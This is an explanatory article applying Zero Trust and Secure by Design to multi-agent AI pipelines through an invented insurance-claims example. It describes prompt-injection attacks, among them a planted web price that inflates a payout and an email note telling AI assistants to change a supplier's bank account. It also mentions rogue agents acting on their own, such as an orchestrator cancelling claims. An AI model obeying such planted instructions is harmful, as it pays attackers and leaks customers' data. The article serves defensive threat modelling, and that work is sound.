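# Applying Zero Trust and Secure by Design to pipelines of cooperating AI agents

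## Multi-agent pipelines and the three security principles

A multi-agent pipeline is a software system in which several language models work on one task, each taking the output of another as its input. Organisations use them for office work that employees used to pass to one another, such as settling insurance claims or approving purchases. The models can query databases, send email and move money, so a pipeline has the security problems of any software with those powers. It also has the distinct problem that a model may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to process.

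Three established security principles apply to systems that an attacker may enter. Assume breach means designing as if an attacker already controls some component. Zero Trust means verifying every request before granting access, regardless of where it comes from. Secure by Design makes a product's maker responsible for building security in from the start, rather than leaving it to the customer. All three predate language-model agents, and how well they apply to them depends on how agents work.

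### Agents, tools and context

An agent is a language model that has a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own next steps. A tool is ordinary software that the agent can call, for example to query a database, search the web or make a bank transfer. To call a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, naming the tool and the values to pass to it. A surrounding program, not the model, recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next output, which may be another request, and the loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the program stops it.

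A model's context is all the text it takes as input when it produces its next output. An agent's context normally starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever configures the agent. The context then includes the task, the agent's earlier steps, any documents it has opened and the results of its tool calls.

A pipeline connects several agents so that the output of one is the input of another. An orchestrator assigns tasks to the agents and routes their messages. Some orchestrators are fixed programs that follow a flowchart. Others are agents themselves and decide which agent acts next, which makes them more flexible but also allows persuasive text to change the route.

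Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the model, as when a customer tells an insurer's chatbot to disregard its rules. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result that the agent handles during a legitimate task, so the person who set the task may be innocent and unaware of the attack. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national agencies wrote in 2026, identifies web search as one route for indirect injection. A pipeline adds another, because an agent that has taken in an attacker's text can pass the text, or its effects, to the next agent.

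### An invented claims pipeline

The following example describes a fictional insurer's pipeline. An orchestrator agent, O, routes all messages between four other agents.

| Agent | Task | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, intake | Summarise new claims | Emails and attachments from claimants | Write summaries |
| B, policy | Check cover | The customer database | Look up customer records |
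| C, assessor | Judge whether a price is reasonable | Web pages | Search the web |
| D, payment | Pay claims | Instructions from O | Pay up to £5,000 a claim, 200 claims a day |

Suppose a pipe bursts in a policyholder's kitchen. She emails the insurer a description of the damage, her policy number and a plumber's invoice for £1,840. A reads the email and the invoice and writes a summary with her name, the policy number, the date, the cause and the amount. O receives the summary and asks B whether the policy was in force on that date and covers water damage. B queries the database and answers yes to both, adding that the policy has an excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays) of £250. B also returns the bank account on her file.

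O then has C check whether £1,840 is a plausible price for the work. C searches the web, reads several tradesmen's price lists and returns a usual range of £1,500 to £2,100. O subtracts the excess and instructs D to pay £1,590 into the account on file. D calls the payment tool, and the policyholder receives her money the same afternoon.

The claimant wrote the email, a plumber wrote the invoice, and people with no connection to the insurer wrote the web pages. Material from all of them passed through O's context, in summary or in full, before O wrote the payment instruction. D received only that instruction, so it could not compare the amount with the invoice or the price lists. Yet D is the agent that pays out the money, up to £1 million on a full day.

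### Older roots: least privilege and checking every access

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, is the classic statement of two ideas that run through later work on access control. It covers computers shared by many people and lists eight principles for designing the mechanisms that keep one user's information from other users.

One principle is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it because it limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs an investigator must examine when someone has misused a permission. They compared it to the military rule of "need to know". In the claims pipeline, least privilege means that B can look up customer records but cannot change them.

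Under what they called complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object for authority. They were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since someone may have withdrawn the permission in the meantime. Applied strictly, the rule means the database must check B's right to a record at every query, even the two-hundredth of the day. A third principle from the same list, fail-safe defaults, bases access on explicit permission, so the system denies any request that no rule covers.

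### Assume breach and Zero Trust

For decades, most organisations protected their networks at the edge. A firewall kept outsiders out, but a device on the inside could reach most of the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020), guideline SP 800-207 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that once attackers get past the perimeter, nothing hinders them from moving on to other machines. Security engineers call this lateral movement.

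The guideline therefore starts from the premise that an attacker is already present and that a network the organisation owns deserves no more trust than any other. This is what "assume breach" means. It sets the case a designer has to plan for but leaves the choice of controls open. The designer of the claims pipeline has to ask, for each of A, B, C, D and O in turn, what would happen if an attacker controlled it, even before anyone has shown how the attacker got in.

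Under Zero Trust, a device does not gain access because of its place on the network. Rose and colleagues trace the idea to US defence work on securing individual transactions, known as "black core", and to the Jericho Forum, a group that publicised the idea in 2004. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" and published the model in 2010. Google built a version for its own staff called BeyondCorp, which Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer described in 2014. Access to an internal application depends on who the user is and on the state of the device, and connecting from inside the office brings no advantage. BeyondCorp assumed that users were people. Valente and Zalewski (2026) say in *Beyond Zero*, Google's proposal for a successor, that this assumption no longer suffices.

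NIST defines Zero Trust as a collection of concepts for minimising uncertainty, which nobody can remove entirely, in making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". This section paraphrases the seven tenets that explain the definition and applies each one to the claims pipeline.

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource. The customer database and the payment system both count, and so does the web-search service.
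2. Secure all communication, wherever on the network it begins. A message from O to D has to meet the same requirements as one from outside the company.
3. Grant access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs. B's access to the customer database opens no door to the payment system.
4. Decide by a dynamic policy that takes in the requester's identity, the state of its software, its behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day. Forty payment requests in a minute at three in the morning can meet a refusal that one request at noon would not.
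5. Monitor the integrity and security of every asset. The insurer needs to know which model, software version and tools each agent is running, and to cut off one that someone has tampered with.
6. Authenticate and authorise before every access, and keep re-evaluating while the session lasts. That B proved its identity in the morning does not settle what it may read in the afternoon.
7. Collect as much information as possible about assets, traffic and requests, and use it to improve the policy. Records of the agents' messages and tool calls belong here.

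The third and sixth tenets clearly resemble Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, but the guideline is looser on one point, since it allows the check for a transaction to have happened "sometime recently" rather than directly before it. Rose and colleagues also call the tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The tenets cover work inside an organisation or with its partners, but not anonymous public or consumer-facing processes, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on the general public. The claims pipeline is therefore only partly within this scope. The insurer can require B and D to prove their identity at every step, but it has to accept email from anyone reporting a burst pipe.

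To implement the tenets, the guideline divides access control between a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. The decision point consists of a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine evaluates the request using the organisation's rules and other evidence, then makes and logs the decision. The administrator then signals the enforcement point to open or close the connection, and can issue a credential valid only for that session.

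When D requests a payment of £1,590, an enforcement point in front of the payment system holds the request. The policy engine checks that the request comes from D, that D may make payments, that the sum is under £5,000 and that fewer than 200 payments have gone out that day. If every check passes, the policy administrator instructs the enforcement point to release the payment. Because neither D nor O takes part in the decision, a compromised D cannot get a £50,000 payment approved, however many times it requests one.

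The location of the enforcement point matters as much as what it checks. Rose and colleagues compare the space behind it to an airport terminal, where passengers pass through one security checkpoint and then mill about near the gates, all of them trusted. The checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it, so the guideline advises moving checks close to the resource and keeping the trusted zone small. An insurer that screened incoming email at A, then let O, B, C and D exchange messages and call tools freely, would leave a large trusted zone behind a single checkpoint.

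### Secure by Design

Assume breach and Zero Trust are mainly for the organisation that runs a system, while Secure by Design is for the company that makes it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, launched a campaign under that name in April 2023. In October it issued a fuller version of the campaign's founding text, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies from more than a dozen countries. The text defines secure-by-design products as those built to give reasonable protection against attackers who seek access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. Makers should first identify the likely threats, then put the protections into the product's blueprint.

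CISA sets out three security principles for manufacturers. They should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, so that the burden does not fall on the customer alone. They should practise "radical transparency and accountability", which includes publishing complete and accurate records of the flaws found in their products. They should also build the organisational structure and leadership to achieve these goals, with top executives treating security as a business priority and not just a technical feature.

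Secure by default, a part of Secure by Design, means that a product resists the most common attacks out of the box, at no extra charge and without any work by the user. CISA compares such protections to the seatbelts in every new car. It argues that a large share of vulnerabilities comes from a small number of root causes that manufacturers, unlike customers, can remove. It does not promise that these products will be free of flaws. CISA extends the three principles to makers of AI systems and models, though it says some of the practices may need to be adapted.

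The campaign has had a difficult two years. It was voluntary from the start, and its main achievement was a seven-part pledge on matters such as default passwords and security patches, which more than 250 companies had signed by April 2025. Its two leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left the government that month. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that software companies had resisted firmer commitments and complained of indirect regulation. It also reported that CISA's acting director expected the agency's approach to "evolve" but its commitment to the principles to continue.

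The principles have outlasted the team. The pledge had 367 signatories by June 2026, up from earlier counts, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a security company's advice to software buyers. In September, CISA again argued for removing recurring weaknesses at the source and shifting the burden from defenders to software makers, as Zorz reported in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026). But the agency has fewer people to make that case, and it was still recovering from major workforce cuts when it published its four-year strategy in October, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026). Some of the advocacy has moved outside government. Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, announced a nonprofit in November that will measure the state of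 software security and push for market and policy incentives to improve it. A company buying agent software in late 2026 can ask whether its supplier has signed the pledge, but a signature shows only that the supplier made a voluntary promise.

### Telling the principles apart

People often invoke the three principles together, and they support one another, but a system can satisfy one and fail another. They are different kinds of statement. Assume breach is a premise about the conditions in which a system operates. Zero Trust is a rule for access while the system is handling requests. Secure by Design is a rule about who builds the protection and when.

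Suppose the insurer buys its agent software from a supplier who ships it with a single password for all the agents and logging switched off. The insurer's engineers spend three months fixing this, giving each agent its own identity and placing an enforcement point in front of every tool. The system now follows Zero Trust because it verifies each request before granting access. It still fails Secure by Design because the insurer had to do this work after the sale, at its own expense, and the supplier will ship the same password to the next buyer.

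In the reverse case, the supplier ships separate identities and working checks, turns them on by default and publishes every flaw it finds. The insurer, in a hurry to launch, configures its payment system to accept any request from the internal network. The supplier has followed Secure by Design, but the deployment still violates the second tenet of Zero Trust.

Assume breach and Zero Trust are harder to separate because the NIST definition of Zero Trust includes the assumption of a breach, but an organization can still follow one without the other. An insurer assumes breach without applying Zero Trust if it caps D's payments, keeps an offline copy of the customer database and rehearses shutting the pipeline down because it expects an attacker to get in one day, but still lets every request between agents through unchecked. A subtler mistake is to check each request at each tool but take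 for granted that the policy engine is sound. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to a Zero Trust architecture, so a team that exempts the engine has failed to assume breach where a compromise would do the most damage.

### Instructions and data in the same text

These principles come from conventional software, which keeps a program's instructions separate from its data. An insurer's claims program, for example, runs code that the insurer's programmers wrote and stores the claimant's words in a field. If a claimant types "approve this claim" into the box for describing the damage, the program only saves the words. The separation sometimes fails. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written program runs them. But engineers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the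 database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

A language model receives both instructions and data as text. The system prompt, the claimant's email and the results of a web search reach it in one sequence, with markers showing where each part begins. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority and to treat the rest as material to work on. This training makes a model less likely to obey an instruction in an email, but nothing in the model's construction prevents it from doing so. The insurer also cannot keep the claimant's words away from A, because A's task is to read them.

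Zero Trust checks can fail to stop a dishonest claimant. Suppose he sends an invoice for £4,900 for the same kitchen repair, having planted text on a web page of prices to make an agent report such a sum as normal. C reads the page and tells O that £4,900 is within the usual range. O subtracts the excess and instructs D to pay £4,650. The enforcement point holds the request while the policy engine checks it against its rules. The request does come from D, the message from O arrived unaltered, the claim exists, and the sum is below the limit. Every check works as designed, and the engine approves the payment.

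The engine verified which agent was making the request and whether that agent was allowed to make it. It did not check the reasons for the request, which the attack had shaped two agents earlier. The insurer could add a rule that no payment may exceed the assessed price, but the assessed price came from C. Monitoring under the fifth tenet would also find nothing wrong, because nobody changed C's software or stole its credentials. C was under the attacker's influence only while the planted text stayed in its context, and it may handle the next claim correctly.

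Assume breach holds up better because it never depended on knowing how an attacker gains control of a component. However, the definition of a breach has to expand to include one that lasts for a single claim and leaves no trace in the code. The difficulty for Secure by Design is removing root causes. CISA recommends, among other investments, moving to programming languages that make whole families of common flaws impossible. Suppliers of language models have no comparable way to remove prompt injection from the model, so the protection they build in has to come largely from the design of the surrounding system.

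In *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed the security of systems that join several large language models (LLMs), focusing on models that run on vehicles and other devices near the user. Of the nine earlier surveys they compared, four dealt with systems of several models, and none took a Zero Trust perspective. They found that many individual defences already fitted Zero Trust, but that a comprehensive framework "remains absent".

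Liu and colleagues went on to propose one of their own, which shows how much of the translation is still unsettled. Their version of least privilege includes answering each request with the least capable model that can do the job, which is quite different from the limits on permissions that Saltzer and Schroeder meant. They also want the system to treat every user input and model output as potentially malicious and to check it by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that it meets a specification. This could work for a payment amount, but someone would have to write a specification for C's opinion on the price of a kitchen repair before the system could verify it.

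## Assessing threats agent by agent and along the chain

Before choosing protections, an insurer needs to know what could go wrong in its pipeline, who could cause it and what it would cost. Security engineers call this threat modelling. For a pipeline, it means examining each agent by itself, then tracing how far an attacker who influences one agent could get through the others.

### Six questions for each agent

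An assessor can ask the same six questions of every agent: who can write to its inputs, who can change its system prompt, what it can read, what it can do, who uses its output and what harm a failure would cause. The first answer should include everyone whose words can end up in the agent's context, even people with no account on any of the insurer's systems.

| Agent | Who can write to its inputs | Who can change its system prompt | What it can read | What it can do | Who uses its output | Cost of a failure |
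|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, intake | Anyone with an email address | Insurer's engineers, software supplier | Emails and attachments | Write summaries | O | False claims go forward, or genuine ones stop |
| B, policy | O, and customers in the fields they fill in | Insurer's engineers, software supplier | Every customer record | Look up records | O | Personal data leaks, or cover is wrong |
| C, assessor | O, and anyone who can publish a web page | Insurer's engineers, software supplier | Web pages, O's questions | Send search queries | O | Wrong prices, or data leaks in a query |
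| D, payment | O | Insurer's engineers, software supplier | O's instructions, including account details | Pay up to £5,000 a claim, 200 claims a day | O, the bank | Money goes to the wrong person |
| O, orchestrator | A, B, C and D | Insurer's engineers, software supplier | Everything the others send it | Assign tasks to B, C and D | B, C and D | Any of the above |

Some of these entries are easy to miss. Customers fill in parts of their own records, so text typed into an address field two years ago can enter B's context today. C's web searches send every query outside the company, and a query can contain a customer's name and policy number. The system-prompt column is the same for all five agents, so an attacker who takes over the engineers' account could reconfigure them all.

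D's row is misleading when read alone. Only O writes to D, which makes D look like the best protected of the five agents, but O's instructions draw on text from strangers.

### STRIDE, MAESTRO, the OWASP list and STPA

Assessors use established methods to identify how the agents in the table can fail. The oldest in common use is STRIDE, which sorts threats into six categories according to the security property they violate. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* applies these categories to each element of a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's components and the data that passes between them.

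- Spoofing violates authentication: someone sends D a payment instruction while posing as O.
- Tampering violates integrity: someone changes the amount while the instruction is on its way.
- Repudiation violates accountability: the logs are so poor that nobody can establish whether O ordered a payment.
- Information disclosure violates confidentiality: B returns the record of the wrong customer.
- Denial of service violates availability: thousands of bogus claims keep A from reaching the real ones.
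- Elevation of privilege violates authorisation: C obtains the right to make payments.

STRIDE is quick to learn and good at finding gaps in logging and authentication. It is less good at identifying attacks like that of the dishonest claimant who plants a false repair price on a web page. He doesn't impersonate anyone, alter any message or gain any permission. An assessor could classify the attack as elevation of privilege, but little in STRIDE would lead them to it when they examine C. In later guidance on AI, Microsoft accepts that the new attack surfaces "do not map cleanly to classic threat models". The security firm Bishop Fox, in *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), attributes the problem to the assumption that each component has a fixed role, whereas an agent can act as a user, a service and a data pipeline at once. It recommends using STRIDE together with a newer method, MAESTRO.

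Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, proposed MAESTRO for systems of agents. It divides a system into seven layers and lists threats for each. In the claims pipeline they would be:

1. the foundation model on which the agents run
2. data operations, such as the customer database
3. the agent framework, meaning the software that runs each agent's loop and passes messages
4. the servers and other infrastructure
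5. evaluation and observability, which covers tests and logs
6. security and compliance, which cuts across all the other layers
7. the agent ecosystem, which includes claimants, websites and the bank.

The layers help an assessor notice parts that a review of only the five agents might miss, such as a tampered software library or false data in the monitoring system that hides an incident. They are less helpful with messages between agents. Huang criticises STRIDE for not explicitly covering how agents interact, but MAESTRO sorts components by type, so A, B, C, D and O all fall in the same layers.

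MAESTRO's *Worked Example* makes up for this by tracing attacks across the layers as a separate step. Its invented system has three agents, which review code, set up servers and release the software. An attacker hides instructions in a proposed code change, and the review agent approves it. The change then passes to staging, where a human reviewer sees two reassuring signals and approves it too. The deployment agent then releases the malicious code using its own legitimate credentials. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Analysing the model layer alone would reveal the hidden instructions but not the release.

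In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of its ten entries to real incidents. One was EchoLeak, in which hidden text in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private data. The meanings in the table below are based on the short definitions in the presentation *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), and the last column applies them to the insurer.

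| Entry | Meaning | Example in the claims pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what an agent is trying to do | An invoice makes A write a false summary |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | B looks up thousands of records for one claim |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | An agent inherits authority it should not have | C finds B's database password in a message |
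| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, prompt or model brings in harmful behaviour | An update to the search tool adds instructions to its results |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code | A's attachment reader runs a program hidden in a file |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False material stays in storage and affects later work | C saves a false price and reuses it next week |
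| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays a message | D receives the same genuine instruction twice |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | C's wrong price leads O to approve and D to pay |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | Persuasive output leads a person to approve something harmful | A claims handler trusts O's confident explanation |
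| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | O cancels claims to clear a backlog |

The list helps assessors remember threats they might overlook. It mixes causes with consequences, though, so a single attack can fall under several entries. For example, the planted price page is a goal hijack at C and a cascading failure by the time D pays. A team could also consider all ten entries for each agent without working out which agents can influence D.

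System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses to avoid. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for safety engineering, where serious accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. After naming the losses, the analyst diagrams who controls what, identifies commands that would be unsafe and looks for reasons a controller might issue them. A command can be unsafe because the controller gives it when it should not, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lets its effect last too long or end too soon.

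For the insurer, one loss is paying money it does not owe. O controls D by telling it to pay, and that command is unsafe if the evidence for the price comes from a source the claimant can write to. An analyst who asks why O would issue it anyway traces the cause to C's reply and then to the web page. STPA therefore finds the attack that is hard to find with STRIDE, as well as accidents, such as O ordering a payment before B has answered. But STPA has no catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the analyst must describe how a controller forms its picture of the situation, which is hard when the controller is a language model. An assessor could use STPA to identify the unsafe commands and the OWASP list to look for ways an attacker might cause each one.

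### How the 2026 surveys classify the threats

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks that involve several agents, analysed 197 works. It treats each attack as a path that starts at the attacker's position, passes through one or more interactions between agents and ends in a failure of the whole system. The four possible positions are outside the system, at its user interface, in control of a member agent and in control of shared infrastructure. The survey also identifies six kinds of interaction, seven kinds of failure and eight recurring paths.

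In these terms, the claimant with the planted web page is an outside attacker. His text enters through C, influences the messages from C to O and from O to D, and leads to a privileged action. Yang and colleagues call this a transitive authorisation failure, in which instructions or authority pass from agent to agent and have effects beyond their original purpose.

They also warn against calling every failure in a multi-agent system a multi-agent failure. Interaction may leave an existing weakness unchanged, make it worse, or create a new one by combining parts that are harmless alone. Some failures, such as collusion, exist only between agents. For other failures, an experimenter can remove the connection between agents and see whether the failure persists. If C would report the same false price when working alone, the weakness is C's own, and the pipeline turns the false report into a payment.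 Across the eight paths, many studies show malicious influence spreading from agent to agent, but few show an attacker exhausting shared resources or lastingly redirecting an agent's goals.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies 116 papers by architectural layer and by how long an attack takes to show its effect. Seven layers and four timescales form a grid of 28 cells. Six of these cells combine the three upper layers (coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem, and governance) with the two slowest timescales. Chu considers the threats in these six cells the most severe, but they hold only 9 of the 144 placements (6.3%), while an even spread would put about 31 there. One person did all the sorting, and the search left out most industry reports and conference talks, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact count.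 Chu also found no benchmark that tests attacks at the two slowest timescales.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 existing frameworks on how well they cover 193 threats in nine categories. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which also publishes the Top 10, scored highest, with 65.3%. On a three-point scale where the minimum acceptable average was 2, the frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism (the same input can produce different behaviour), averaging 1.23, and data leakage, averaging 1.34.

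The ranking is more useful to a buyer than the percentages. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers the majority of any category, so the 65.3% is probably a share of the maximum score, not of the threats. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, it corresponds to an average of 1.96, just below the minimum. The threats came from a generative model, which produced about 1,700 candidates for an expert to review. The researchers prompted the model to exclude risks that several NIST publications already address, so low scores for NIST's frameworks partly result from the study's design.

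### The pipeline as a graph

All these methods can examine one component at a time, which can make an unsafe system look safe. *AgentRFC* (2026), which analyzes agent protocols, warns that guarantees that hold for each protocol separately can break when a system combines them. It calls the missing property composition safety. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case that the security company Snyk reported. An agent had access to two tool servers, one for fetching web pages and another for converting files. Hidden instructions on a web page made the agent read local files and send them to the attacker. Each tool call looked valid, and the harm was visible only in the whole sequence.

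A graph shows such sequences before they happen. Each agent is a point, and an arrow, called an edge, runs from X to Y wherever text that X writes enters Y's context. The claims pipeline has seven edges: one from A to O, three from O to B, C and D, and three back from B, C and D to O, assuming that D reports each completed payment.

An agent's effective authority is its own permissions plus those of every agent its messages can steer. Yang and colleagues use the similar phrase "reachable authority". If P(X) is the set of agent X's own permissions, and R(X) is the set containing X and every agent reachable from X by following outgoing edges, then X's effective authority E(X) is the union of P(Y) for every Y in R(X).

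C's own permission is to search the web. An edge leads from C to O, and others lead from O to B and D, so R(C) is {C, O, B, D}. The union of their permissions is {search the web, look up customer records, pay claims}. Anyone who can get C to read a web page may therefore be able to influence a payment, although C has no access to the payment tool. The unions for the other four agents contain the same three permissions, and A's also includes writing summaries. Free text passing through O has recombined the permissions that the insurer divided among specialised agents.

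Now suppose C may answer O only with two numbers, the low and high ends of the usual price. A conventional program checks that both are whole numbers from 0 to 5,000, that the low one does not exceed the high one, and that the answer contains nothing else. Text C writes can no longer enter O's context, so the edge from C to O disappears.

| Design | Other agents that C's text can reach | C's effective authority |
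|---|---|---|
| C answers O in free text | O, B, D | Search the web, look up records, pay claims |
| C answers O in a checked form | None | Search the web |
| Checked form, plus a notes file that C writes and D reads | D, O, B | Search the web, look up records, pay claims |

The numbers in the form can still be false. The planted page could lead C to return a range of £1,500 to £5,000, and O would then accept the inflated invoice of £4,900. But the attacker can no longer use C's answer to request another customer's record or a different bank account. He can still misstate one price within fixed limits, and the insurer can check that price against another source.

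The last row of the table shows how easily a removed edge can return. Someone adds a shared notes file for convenience, C writes to it and D reads it. Because D reports to O in free text, C regains everything it had lost. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) treats shared files in coding systems as channels between agents. In its design, when an agent that has read sensitive material writes to a file, the file is marked, and the mark passes to any agent that opens it. The system then blocks that agent from using the network or running programs unless an authorised step has cleaned the file.

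A graph drawn from memory will miss some of these edges. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, took them from the system's configuration. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a formal proof that it enforces the permissions in its configuration. Each agent ran in its own compartment, and the kernel blocked any call or shared memory that the configuration did not list, so the graph described what the agents could actually reach. This works when the agents and their connections are fixed before the system starts, as in the claims pipeline, but not when agents create other agents while running.

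### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules of thumb limit which capabilities an agent may combine. The first concerns what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data, and that the reliable defence is to remove one of them.

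Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, within one session, an agent have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state (such as by deleting a file or making a payment) or communicate externally. If a task needs all three in the same context, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check must approve what it does.

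Every agent in the claims pipeline satisfies the Rule of Two if we count only outside sources and the agent's own tools. Agent A processes untrusted emails, and B has private data. C reads untrusted pages and communicates externally through its queries. D sees account details and can make payments. O receives private data from B and has no tools of its own.

The pipeline as a whole has all three properties, and messages between the agents connect them. An instruction in a claimant's email can reach O through A's summary. O can then ask B for someone else's record and include it in a question to C, which sends it out in a web query. Because each agent has its own context, someone reading the rule literally might count each as a separate session and approve the design. That would defeat the rule's purpose, which Meta describes as preventing an attack from completing the full path.

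Alhindi turned the rule into a test for teams. A team fails if untrusted text and private data can both reach some agent that can change state or send something out. In the claims pipeline, both C and D meet that condition, and it takes several changes to clear them:

1. With the checked form on C's answers, text from the web no longer reaches D, but text from emails still does, through A and O.
2. A second form reduces A's summary to a policy number, a date, an amount and a cause chosen from a list. The claimant's name has to go, because it is free text, and B can find it from the policy number. D is now clear of untrusted text.
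3. C still fails, because O's questions to it may contain private data and C reads hostile pages. A third form limits those questions to a type of repair and a region, both from fixed lists.

The pipeline now passes, as long as the text in the customer database is trustworthy. If the fields customers fill in count as untrusted, B's answers carry both untrusted text and private data to O and then to D, so D fails again until B also answers in a form.

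A design that passes the Rule of Two can still be unsafe. Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), objected that the rule allows untrusted input to be combined with the power to change state, which can do harm even when no private data is involved. This objection is especially relevant to payments, because a claimant who can steer D needs no customer records to take the insurer's money. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

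### Testing the graph, and the case against it

Alhindi compared the graph's predictions with a running system, an invented accounts-payable team of five agents. An email agent read suppliers' messages, an invoice agent checked them, a coordinator kept the bank's list of payees, and the other two approved and made payments. Each agent followed the Rule of Two on its own, but the graph showed that four of the five broke it when they worked as a team. The test email came from a supplier's usual address and included a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account.

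In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a program that used no model and extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent and no account changed. These results support the graph's main prediction, but the experiment used one team, one email and a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the rates may differ in other systems.

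The same figures can be used to argue that reachability overstates the threat, because it treats every message as if it could steer its reader, and most could not. The note failed to reach the coordinator in 17 of the 40 runs, and in 16 of the 23 where it arrived, the coordinator left the account alone. The graph also marked the payment agent as reachable, yet no money went to the attacker in any run. Newer models may resist injection even better. In August 2026, Willison reported on a test that Anthropic had commissioned of its coding tool's automatic mode, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Yang and colleagues also note that connecting agents does not always make a system less secure. If an insurer cut every edge in the graph, it might only prevent attacks that would have failed anyway, and it would lose the flexibility it wanted from agents.

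The objection is right about likelihood, but reachability gives an upper bound on what an attacker could influence if every message on the path worked. A designer who assumes breach needs that bound because attackers can try again. Even 720 independent attempts without a success would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and these attempts drew on only 72 scenarios. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before treating the problem as solved. If C read a planted page for 200 claims in a day, and each reading gave the attacker an independent 0.4% chance, the attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

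Reachability is less useful for setting priorities. In a pipeline where everything passes through one orchestrator in free text, it gives all five agents the same authority. To choose which edge to deal with first, the insurer needs the last column of the per-agent table, which records the consequences of a failure, and tests of how often a hostile message gets across each edge. The edges leading to D should have a checked form even if few hostile messages get across in those tests, because a payment is hard to reverse. On an edge that leads only to a summary for a human reader, the insurer could reasonably keep free text and monitor it.

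## Checking what enters the pipeline from outside

Text from people the insurer does not control enters the claims pipeline through A's emails, C's web pages and the customer records that B looks up. Checking this text on arrival involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether it comes from the person or organisation it appears to come from, whether what it states is true, and whether it contains instructions that could steer the model reading it.

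### Authentic, true and free of instructions

A good answer to one question tells the insurer little about the other two.

| What arrives | Authentic source? | True content? | Carries instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policyholder's account of a burst pipe, with the plumber's invoice | Yes | Yes | No |
| An impostor's email with correct details of her damage | No | Yes | No |
| A real tradesman's web page that overstates the usual price | Yes | No | No |
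| A plumber's correct invoice with a hidden note telling AI assistants to skip the cover check | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each column needs its own check. A digital signature can show that an email came unaltered from the claimant's mail provider, but not that a pipe burst. A surveyor can confirm that the pipe burst but miss white text on a white background. The email in Alhindi's accounts-payable experiment would have passed the first two checks because it came from the supplier's usual address with a genuine invoice attached.

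The same confusion arises with tools. The AI company Anthropic warns in *How we contain Claude across products* that auditing a connector (software linking an agent to an outside service) does not audit the data that comes through it. A connector to the code-sharing site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a file with planted instructions into the model's context. The insurer may have reviewed every line of B's database tool without reading what customers typed into their address fields. Chu traced every tool-related attack in his survey to a single cause, which is that the agent trusts the wrong source of instructions. He calls this "principal trust inversion."

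The third question is also harder to define than the table suggests. An ordinary claim may contain an instruction such as "Please pay the plumber directly." The wording alone cannot show whether the writer is entitled to make that decision, which is the test that matters.

### Why a filter is not enough

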